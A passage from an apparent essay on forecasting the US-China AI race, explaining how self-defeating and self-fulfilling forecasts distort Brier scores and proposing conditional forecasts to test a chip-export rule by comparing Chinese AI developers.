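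### Why prevention spoils the score

Suppose an analyst believes that China has a 60% chance of taking the lead by a certain date if Washington does nothing, and a 10% chance if it acts. The analyst publishes only the 60%. The forecast alarms Washington into acting, and China does not take the lead. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 a forecast of 50% would get, even though both of the analyst's estimates may have been correct.

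One solution is to forecast the response as well. If the analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Washington will act, the overall probability is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. That forecast would score 0.04. But 20% sounds much less alarming than 60%, so publishing it might make Washington less likely to act, and then 20% would be too low.

The analyst needs a figure that remains correct after people have read it. Suppose the real probability of an event starts at 60%, and every 10 points in the published forecast prompt enough prevention to cut it by 5 points. If the published forecast is f, the real probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5f. The two are equal only at 40%, so only that forecast will still be correct once it is public. In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon showed that such figures can exist for election forecasts that influence voters. Finding one for AI would require knowing how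 strongly governments react to forecasts, which nobody has measured.

Self-fulfilling forecasts create a different problem, because analysts can improve their scores by making extreme predictions. Suppose the chance that two countries race rises linearly from 10% if analysts publish a forecast of 0% to 90% if they publish 100%. A forecast of 50% then matches the true chance exactly and has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Forecasts of 0% and 100% each have an expected score of 0.10, because each makes the outcome it predicts more likely. Analysts normally get their best expected score by stating what they believe, but here they get it by choosing an extreme. Someone who has confidently predicted an AI race for years could therefore score well partly because their forecasts helped start one.

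Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by publishing two conditional forecasts, one with the policy and one without. Only one can be tested, but comparing companies within a country can partly make up for the missing test. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia, while other Chinese developers probably relied less on rented computing. If the November rule slows China down, the companies that rented most should fall behind their Chinese rivals during 2027. If they all slow down equally, the cause is probably something else, such as the American defences against distillation. If none of them slows down, either the rule was too weak or the danger it addressed was smaller than its supporters thought, and the licensing records might help to show which.
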